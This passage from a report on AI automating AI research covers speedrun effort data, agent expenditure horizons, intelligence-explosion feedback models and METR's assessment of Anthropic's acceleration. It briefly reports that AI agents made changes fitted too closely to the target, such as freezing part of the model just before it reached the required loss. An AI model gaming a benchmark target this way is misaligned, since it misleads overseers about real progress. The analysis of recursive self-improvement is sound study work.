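Because the speedrun measures time, a program that keeps the chips busier counts as progress even if training takes just as many calculations. METR notes that the 700-fold improvement since GPT-2, which Cunningham and colleagues use as a gauge of algorithmic efficiency, is also a saving in time on fixed hardware. Two analyses put the saving in calculations at only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. Within the speedrun, the gap seems smaller. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an online essay, used AI models to estimate the calculations behind the records and found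 that they fell about as fast as training time.

### The effort behind each gain

In July, METR (2026) estimated how much work went into the first 82 records. Two prolific contributors said that six of their records, which together cut training time by 9.8 percent, had taken about 142 hours, or 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also used an AI model to estimate the hours behind every record from the record's code and discussion, then raised these estimates by 58 percent to match what the contributors reported. The total was about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. One of the contributors said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each of the two had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute, so METR left it out of the total.

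The first $50,000 of work made training about 14 times faster, at roughly $200 for each 1 percent reduction in time. The next $200,000 cut the remaining time by 57 percent. That equals 84 successive 1 percent reductions at about $2,400 each, which METR rounds to $2,500, or 16 hours of work.

These figures support very different values of β. In the second period, the effort needed for a 1 percent gain stayed about the same while the speed of training roughly doubled, so METR puts β near zero over that range but doubts that this would hold over a wider one. Fitting the law of motion to both periods, with λ = 1, gives a β of about 1.9. This is probably too high, because METR could not count the work that went into techniques the early contributors borrowed. METR estimates that original ideas took about eight times as many hours per 1 percent gain as borrowed ones.

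The estimate near zero is weak too. The AI model's figures agreed poorly with the contributors' own, and it estimated about seven hours for one record that had taken 40. The main estimate also leaves out around 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported. Both said the remaining ideas were getting harder to find, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. The effort needed per gain can therefore stay steady even as ideas become harder to find.

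Brunborg's result shows that a smooth trend can badly mispredict later results. After the first 19 records, none that METR studied cut training time by more than 8 percent. At METR's rate, cutting it from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds would have taken about 2,800 hours of work, far more than METR's estimate for the first 82 records combined.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, propose a model of how AI agents can set records without replacing human researchers. Possible improvements are apples at different heights on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an agent can reach only the lower ones. Each dollar spent on either yields a fixed fraction of the apples still within reach, and the agent finds low apples more cheaply. Each apple can be picked only once.

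If h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share left on the tree is

h · e^(−u·x − v·y) + (1 − h) · e^(−u·x)

where x is spending on people, y is spending on the agent, and u and v are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples and the second the high ones. Spending more on the agent shrinks the first term toward zero but has no effect on the second.

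Suppose a tree has 100 apples, and the agent can reach 20 of them. For each $1,000 spent on the agent, it finds half of the reachable apples that are left. For each $1,000 spent on people, they find 5 percent of all the apples that are left.

| Total spending | Apples picked by the agent alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| $2,000 | 15 | 9.8 |
| $4,000 | 18.8 | 18.5 |
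| $8,000 | 19.9 | 33.7 |

The agent starts out twice as fast, but people overtake it at just over $4,000. Another $4,000 would get about one more apple from the agent and 15 more from people. The best plan is therefore to spend money on the agent first and then switch to people. After the first $2,000 has gone to the agent, it would find 2.5 apples with the next $1,000, while people would find 4.25 with the same money.

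If a new model can reach 40 apples, the first $1,000 spent on it yields at least ten more, and progress then levels off again near 40. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smoother, partly because companies release new models often and human discoveries create new opportunities for agents.

An agent can also improve on years of human work. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, ten of the remaining 50 are within the agent's reach, so it can raise the total picked from 50 to 60. It would do much worse on a tree where an earlier agent had picked the low apples, even if 50 apples were left there too. The law of motion cannot represent this difference because it describes the state of a technology with a single number, A. So estimates of the return to research that are based on human effort may not apply to agents.

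Cunningham and Shetty also consider agents whose discoveries improve the next generation of agents. Without further human work, progress then sustains itself only if each apple picked extends the agents' reach to more than one new apple.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to get a temporary burst, in which AI speeds up only one part of training. The parts it does not improve soon limit the total gain, as in Amdahl's law.

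A weakness of the apple-picking model is that it can explain almost any plateau after the fact, because it defines a low apple as whatever an agent can find. The model is easier to test on repeated runs, where it predicts that running the same agent again will achieve little, while running a more capable one will produce a new burst of progress.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In the example, the agent gives a larger improvement than people for the same money until the budget reaches about $4,000, above which people do better. METR calls this budget the agent's expenditure horizon.

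METR measured the horizon for six AI models, using its estimate that a 1 percent gain costs people $2,500. Each agent started from the speedrun's 78th record, 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on running the model and on experiments using 32 chips. Experiments took 70 to 90 percent of the budget in most runs, which METR thinks was inefficient.

Training times vary by chance, so METR timed each claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have made no real progress. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut training time by about 1.5 and 1 percent, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

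The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Other changes, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required loss, were fitted too closely to the target. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", although GPT-5.5 also found a good way to load data faster.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

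| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people can make a 1 percent gain for $1,000, they overtake the agents almost immediately. Once an agent has stopped improving, its horizon is its total percentage gain multiplied by what a 1 percent gain costs people. At the highest price, $10,000, a gain of 1.44 percent gives a horizon of $14,400. Because the horizon depends on the human price, the size of the gain is easier to interpret.

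The runs only partly match the apple-picking model. Gains from the two oldest models leveled off quickly, but those from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept growing roughly with the logarithm of spending. Each doubling of the budget added a similar amount, so returns declined steeply but did not plateau. The starting record also included earlier AI contributions, so some of the easy improvements may already have been made. An agent run by the researcher Andrej Karpathy did better on a different small training program, which far fewer people had probably worked on. It tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by around 11 percent.

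Later models seem to make much more progress. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent, and Fable 5 closed 82 percent. Fable 5 cut the steps from about 3,290 to 3,010 in the first day and to 2,726 over the next week or so. Its progress clearly slowed but again did not plateau, since it removed about as many steps in the first day as in the rest of the run.

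These comparisons are imprecise because GPT-5.5's best run lasted about one day and Fable 5's lasted nearly nine. Agents may also have learned some of the human improvements from their training data. When METR started agents from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR discarded those runs and found no sign that the models had learned about any records after the 78th.

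METR also varied how much compute the agents could use. In an informal comparison, agents with four machines instead of one used up their budget for running the model about twice as fast and seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments. Randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute or staff would better test how each input affects progress. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post, argues that such experiments probably wouldn't settle much yet, because agents that can do only part of the research will run into diminishing returns even if later agents that can do all of it would not.

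### Other long-running contests

The pattern of gains differs widely between problems. METR's *Q* (2026), a survey of public records of discovery, includes seven problems in which people try to make algorithms more efficient. The chess program Stockfish gained about 50 Elo points a year from 2013 to 2026, with no sign of speeding up, although its developers ran more and more tests.

Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems, became 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent faster in four successive yearly releases. A forecast based on the first three gains would have been far too high for the fourth.

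Progress on matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing, nearly stopped. Mathematicians measure it by an exponent that describes how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the matrices. They lowered the best proven exponent from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, but six improvements between 2010 and 2024 lowered it by only 0.0024. Progress slowed well before the exponent reached 2, its known lower limit.

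### What a speedrun cannot measure

The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, while some leading open models have a trillion. A trick that saves time on a small model may not help a large one, and an improvement that works only at large scale cannot set a speedrun record. Some ideas do carry over, such as Muon, which developers have used to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. N-gram hints may be less useful to large models, which have more capacity to learn common sequences without them.

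Testing an idea in the speedrun takes minutes, even with repeated runs. At an AI company, checking whether a new method works at full scale can cost millions of dollars, so the speedrun probably understates how much compute researchers need for experiments. The public list also leaves out failed attempts, which took most of the contributors' time.

Contestants with a fixed goal also get no credit for finding a better one. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems produced the first reasoning models, but it would not have counted in a contest to predict web text. Even if contestants ran out of ways to reach a loss of 3.28 sooner, AI researchers could still make progress by training models to do something else.

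## Models in which AI supplies the research effort

Until recently, increasing the research effort behind AI progress required more people and more chips. AI systems that can do research are another source of effort, so each improvement in AI adds to the effort available for the next one.

In the simplest version of this loop, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and progress speeds up if the return to research, r, is above 1. At AI companies today, people still choose and check much of the work, and experiments need chips however good the researchers are. Several models from 2025 and 2026 account for both constraints.

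### Three links in the loop

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. With no growth in staff or chips, progress accelerates if

r · ε_R · ε_C > 1

Here ε_R is the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by 1 percent, and ε_C is the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent.

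The condition follows from the law of motion. When A rises by 1 percent, capability rises by ε_C percent and research effort by ε_R · ε_C percent, which speeds up research by λ · ε_R · ε_C percent. Harder ideas slow the growth rate by β percent. Growth speeds up if the gain is larger than the loss, and dividing both by β gives the condition above.

If AI does all the research and doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, ε_R · ε_C equals 1 and the condition is r > 1. If AI contributes less than that, r has to be higher.

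In this model, if r is low enough, progress could slow down even after AI automates all of AI research. The model therefore doesn't support the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion.

### What an extra ECI point has to deliver

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. They set ε_C at 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and the ECI. They have almost no evidence about the size of ε_R, so they calculate that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Since they define capability as the exponential of the ECI, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

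The 15 percent figure comes from the calibration, which implies that better algorithms add about 7 ECI points if A triples in a year. Research effort also triples in that year, or grows by about 15 percent for each point gained. AI progress can sustain itself if each new point brings in at least as much effort as it took to produce.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive. Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside the company's first coding agent. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is about 9 percent per point over 16 points, and reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold increase.

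Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not self-sustaining over this period, but they call the calculation very rough and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also describes how much faster engineers work, and engineers' work is only one input to research. If labor made up a third of research effort and nothing else changed, a fourfold gain in labor would raise total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

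Other uncertainties could reverse the conclusion. The 9 percent is an average, and the gain per point has probably been growing. If the first 10 points raised research effort by half and the last six accounted for the rest of the fourfold increase, the recent gain would be about 18 percent per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r, falling to about 8 percent when r is 2 and rising to about 31 percent when r is 0.5. Published estimates of r cover that whole range, so the same fourfold speed-up could fall on either side of the threshold.

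A second approach uses spending data instead of surveys of engineers. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the effect of AI labor on research should match its share of spending. Older estimates suggest that one extra ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more inference compute. For one point to raise total research effort by 15 percent, inference for AI researchers would have to make up at least half of all research spending. Companies have not published this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. They also caution that the 15 to 30 percent range comes from combining two studies that used different tasks and models.

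The basic condition also leaves out improvements that make AI cheaper to run. These let a company run more AI researchers, who can then improve both training and running efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by adding a second term to the left side of the condition, so the total could exceed 1 even if the main loop falls short. They judge that this extra loop is currently weak, because the agents in METR's speedrun tests soon gained little from additional spending. More recent agents have kept improving for longer.

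### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

Even very good AI researchers may have to wait for experiments. Whether this stops the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, written σ (sigma). It measures how much a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using 2 percent more compute per worker, σ is 2.

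When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Researchers might design each experiment more carefully or learn more from small ones. When σ is below 1, labor and compute are complements, and a shortage of either eventually limits progress. The table shows what happens if a company has 100 times as much research labor and the same compute, assuming both inputs start out equally important.

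| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with 100 times the labor | Limit with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | None |
| 2.58 | 35-fold | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which progress accelerates if AI can fully replace human researchers but the number of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, the usual condition r > 1 applies. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labor's share of research, so a labor share of one third would require r above 3. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if β is negative. They consider a negative β implausible because human researchers alone would then already be enough to cause an explosion.

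Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 company-year observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If labor and compute were complements, companies should have spent a growing share of their budgets on people to keep labor from becoming the bottleneck. That share fell instead, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

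Their other estimate counts experiments instead of calculations. It assumes that researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, which have grown enormously. For example, if the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest training run becomes 100 times larger, an experiment at a fixed fraction of that size costs ten times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as they would if they could not replace experiments with labor. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

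The two results conflict because they make different assumptions about whether experiments have to grow along with the best models. The data can't settle this because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute and assumed it was one third of training compute at every company and in every year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also helps explain why the second version fits the data so closely (R² = 0.98), since that version uses training compute to predict a quantity calculated from training compute.

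Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that better software also lets a company run more experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs then grow at the same rate, so neither becomes a bottleneck, and the condition is again r > 1 whatever the value of σ. If σ is below 1 and efficiency in running experiments improves more slowly than efficiency in running AI researchers, the slower rate sets the limit.

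This reply is weaker if experiments have to be run at the scale of the best models. Suppose a company has enough compute for ten experiments at the scale of its best model, and its algorithms become ten times as efficient. It can now run 100 experiments on models as capable as the old one. But if it uses the better algorithms to train a more capable model with the same compute, it can still run only ten experiments at the scale of the new model. The company could keep testing ideas on the less capable models, but it might then miss the many improvements that work only at large scale.

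### More AI labor and more capable AI

Human labor, like chips, can limit research. Tadepalli models research as a set of tasks. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. Every task is necessary to some degree, so σ, which here describes substitution between tasks, is below 1. AI progress has two separate effects. Greater efficiency increases the AI labor that a fixed stock of chips provides, and greater capability increases the share of tasks that AI can do.

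The next table applies Tadepalli's formula to a company with 100 human researchers and a σ of 0.61. It shows the company's total research capacity as an equivalent number of human researchers.

| AI labor, in human equivalents | Capacity if AI can do 50% of tasks | Capacity if AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 272 | 300 |
| 2,000 | 477 | 2,010 |
| 20,000 | 561 | 10,400 |
| Unlimited | 591 | 36,700 |

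If AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labor raises capacity less than sixfold, because the company is waiting for people to do the rest. And if the chips provide the equivalent of only 200 researchers, extending AI to 90 percent of tasks hardly helps, since it spreads the same labor over more work. Sustained acceleration therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Tadepalli expresses this as two returns that both have to exceed 1:

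r_E = g_E / g_R  and  r_C = k · s · g_H / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

Here g_E is the growth rate of running efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research staff. The efficiency return r_E is the estimate of 1.07 described earlier.

To calculate the capability return r_C, Tadepalli estimates the automated share of AI research from METR's time horizon, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so g_H is 1.93 log points a year. About 46 percent of that growth came from better software, which gives s. The parameter k describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. Its estimated value of 1.31 means each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still have to do. With a σ of 0.61, r_C is 3.45.

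Both returns are above 1, but the capability return is uncertain. The estimate of k relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers k to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4. There is also no direct estimate of σ for research tasks. If AI and human tasks could not substitute for each other at all, r_C would be about 1.3, or about 0.5 with the lower k. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so an AI system that can do an eight-hour METR task may fail at an eight-hour task in real research.

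Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations to test the effect of this uncertainty, drawing each input's value from a plausible range. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the simulations, only the capability return did in 37 percent, only the efficiency return did in 7 percent, and neither did in 7 percent.

The 49 percent share depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, so it is not the probability that AI progress will become self-sustaining. Both returns exceeded 1 in 85 percent of the simulations in the top fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the bottom fifth. The simulations also assume that the model is correct. The model leaves out experimental compute, which could prevent an acceleration, as well as full automation and AI with better research judgment than any person, which could make one more likely.

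A more reliable finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for learning all the other inputs together.

The two calibrations seem to disagree because they concern different times. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already adds enough to research effort for progress to sustain itself. Tadepalli asks what will happen in the long run, once AI does most of the research, if efficiency and capability keep responding to effort as they have so far. AI could fall short of the first standard now and still meet the second later. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* expresses more confidence about the later stage, concluding that the feedback loop could radically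 accelerate progress despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, though it describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

### Rising difficulty as a minor friction

Genewein and colleagues suspect that rising difficulty will be "perhaps only a minor friction" once AI systems are useful researchers. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could match the chip industry's 18-fold expansion of research in about 15 months.

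Research effort has grown much faster in AI than in chips, so the comparison with chips makes the problem look easier than it is. If AI research effort has to keep tripling every year to keep progress on trend, an 18-fold increase is enough for only about two years and eight months. How fast the supply of AI researchers can keep growing therefore matters more than a one-time increase.

A tenfold yearly increase would be more than enough if AI researchers were the only input. Genewein and colleagues get this figure by multiplying a 2.5-fold rise in spending on hardware, a 1.5-fold improvement in what each dollar buys and a threefold gain from better algorithms, then rounding down. But with a fixed stock of chips, only the threefold gain remains, which is exactly what the trend requires if r is 1. Rising difficulty is therefore a minor obstacle as long as companies keep buying many more chips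 each year, but it could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down if that growth stops.

Genewein and colleagues also limit their argument to the thinking part of research, since AI researchers still have to run experiments and collect data. They expect progress in any field to slow eventually because it takes too many resources. They are unsure whether AI research has already reached that point or automation will first make it far more productive.

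### Acceleration without a singularity

Once AI progress does sustain itself, the standard equations predict that it reaches infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this prediction depends on the form of the equations. Most models assume that the speed of progress is proportional to some power of A. In such models, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord's counterexample is

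dA/dt = A · log A

Here the growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at every date. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three.

This equation could describe AI research. If AI does all the research and β is zero, Phil Trammell's suggestion implies that the speed of research rises only with the logarithm of effort. If β is even slightly above zero, difficulty eventually outgrows the benefit of more researchers and progress slows. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also considers limits on parallel research, whereas the conventional view is that a historical r above 1 is enough for an explosion.

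Ord points to the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. A singularity requires this time to shrink toward zero. In the earlier example with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the tenth doubling of A takes about nine days and the twentieth about six and a half hours. No company could train and test a new model that quickly today. If each generation takes at least a month, A can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the improvement in each generation. It could still grow faster than exponentially if each generation multiplied A by more than the last.

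Ord also points out that models of this kind mostly describe an explosion in efficiency, in which the same chips run more and more AI researchers of about human ability. Those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, so he treats the models as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

### When revenue buys more compute

The models so far hold the number of chips fixed. But better AI also earns more money, which companies can spend on chips, data and staff. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth in the whole economy becomes explosive if every dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

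Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model. Extra revenue pays for more training compute and data, which raise capability directly, and for more experimental and inference compute, which speed up research. Progress sustains itself if the strengths of the loops sum to more than 1. It could therefore sustain itself even if the strength of the research loop alone were below 1.

They haven't estimated the total, but their figures allow a rough calculation. At 9 percent more research effort per ECI point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.56, which leaves 0.44 for the economic loops to supply. In their calibration, training compute raises capability as much as algorithmic efficiency does. If we count only training compute, each extra ECI point would have to raise spending on it by about 7 percent. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the best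 ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, so revenue has grown by about 8 percent per point.

That would be just enough if better models caused all revenue growth and companies spent the revenue in the same proportions as before, but neither is likely. Revenue also grows because more people start using existing models. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies fund most of their spending with money from investors, who might provide more or less than revenue alone would justify.

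The loop is much weaker across the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three. This may be partly because AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making a training program run faster. Progress on such tasks can speed up AI research without making AI much more useful to customers, so the research loop could strengthen while the economic loop does not.

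Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model both kinds of loop across several research sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Progress in one sector can help another, as when better chips speed up software research. They run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, assuming that AI fully automates software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, which is the capability Tadepalli tries to measure.

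Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These odds are judgments rather than measurements, and they assume that AI has already automated the research.

The feedback loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also likely to be the slowest. A company can install better software on all its chips within days, while a new chip factory or data center takes years to build. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration shows whether growth will speed up but not how long each turn of the loop takes. Spending also doesn't always produce computing capacity. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center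 projects in the first three months of 2026.

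## Observed effects of AI on the pace of AI research

During 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators began to publish measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, with conflicting results. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the speedup. Both findings depend heavily on capability indexes that the companies compute from their own tests.

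### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay them but let them use its models for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they never tried the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capability and safety work.

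The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the earlier index scores and another to the later ones, then comparing the slopes. METR estimated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

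That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A low starting rate can inflate a ratio of slopes. For example, if an index climbs 19 points a year now and climbed 10 before, the ratio is 1.9. If the earlier rate was actually 13.6 points, the same recent progress gives a ratio of 1.4.

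A single large improvement could also look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally gains 14 points a year and one new method adds another 12.6. The index rises 1.9 times as fast that year, then gains only 14 points the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern, with one jump at the Mythos model. Including the newer internal models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times and makes a lasting change more plausible.

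METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but a ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Taking 80 percent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same result (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

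*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated reason is that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and forecasts. Outsiders would need the algorithmic progress estimates, along with the growth in staff and compute, to calculate a single company's return to research.

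METR had reasons to be lenient, since it depends on companies for future access and one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. METR also had a reason to be skeptical because, according to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

The exact ratio matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. As Cotra (2026) summarizes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold. That is less clear if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, because the policy compares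 current progress with the fastest earlier rate. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What a doubled pace would require

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If so, all the extra progress must have come from better methods, and algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the index did.

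In the earlier example, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, so effective compute grows twelvefold. The ECI rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so for the ECI to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 144-fold a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 36-fold a year, which is 3.3 times the old rate on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the same calculation for other ratios.

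| Pace of the index, relative to before | Yearly rise in effective compute | Yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency | Algorithmic progress, relative to before | Yearly growth in effort to hold the pace, if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 1.7-fold |
| 1.4 | 32-fold | 8-fold | 1.9 | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 144-fold | 36-fold | 3.3 | 6-fold |
| 3 | 1,728-fold | 432-fold | 5.5 | 21-fold |

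Efficiency here includes better data and anything else that training compute does not explain.

With λ = 1, reaching the doubled pace would take 3.3 times as much research effort as on the old trend. Sustaining that pace would be harder, because faster progress also uses up ideas faster. Effort would have to grow sixfold a year if r, the return to research, is 2, and 36-fold a year if r is 1. Staff and chips at AI companies have grown much more slowly than that. If the doubled pace lasts for several years without faster growth in compute, then either AI must be adding research effort extremely quickly or r must be well above 1. One fast year after a new training method became available would be much weaker evidence for either explanation.

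### Code, surveys and automation at Anthropic

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that by the third quarter the figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

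METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that even the eightfold figure implies that each researcher's effective output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simple version of the argument, coding has a fixed weight in research. If that weight is one third and nothing else changes, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. AI systems can write longer programs than a person would have written for the same task, and a company may also produce code that it wouldn't have considered worth an engineer's time.

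Staff estimates are another weak measure. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

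The meaning of these answers is often unclear too. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives a strict definition of the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported earlier. Under this definition, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered such a large gain very unlikely.

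METR's estimate can be used as a rough check on the polls. If AI alone made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, algorithmic progress would be about 2.6 times as fast in the example above. With labor weighted at one third of research effort and λ = 1, this would require 17 times as much labor as on the old trend. With a weight of 78 percent, as the interviews cited by Davidson and Houlden imply, it would require only 3.4 times as much. A doubled pace is therefore consistent with a 12-fold gain in labor, but also with much smaller gains.

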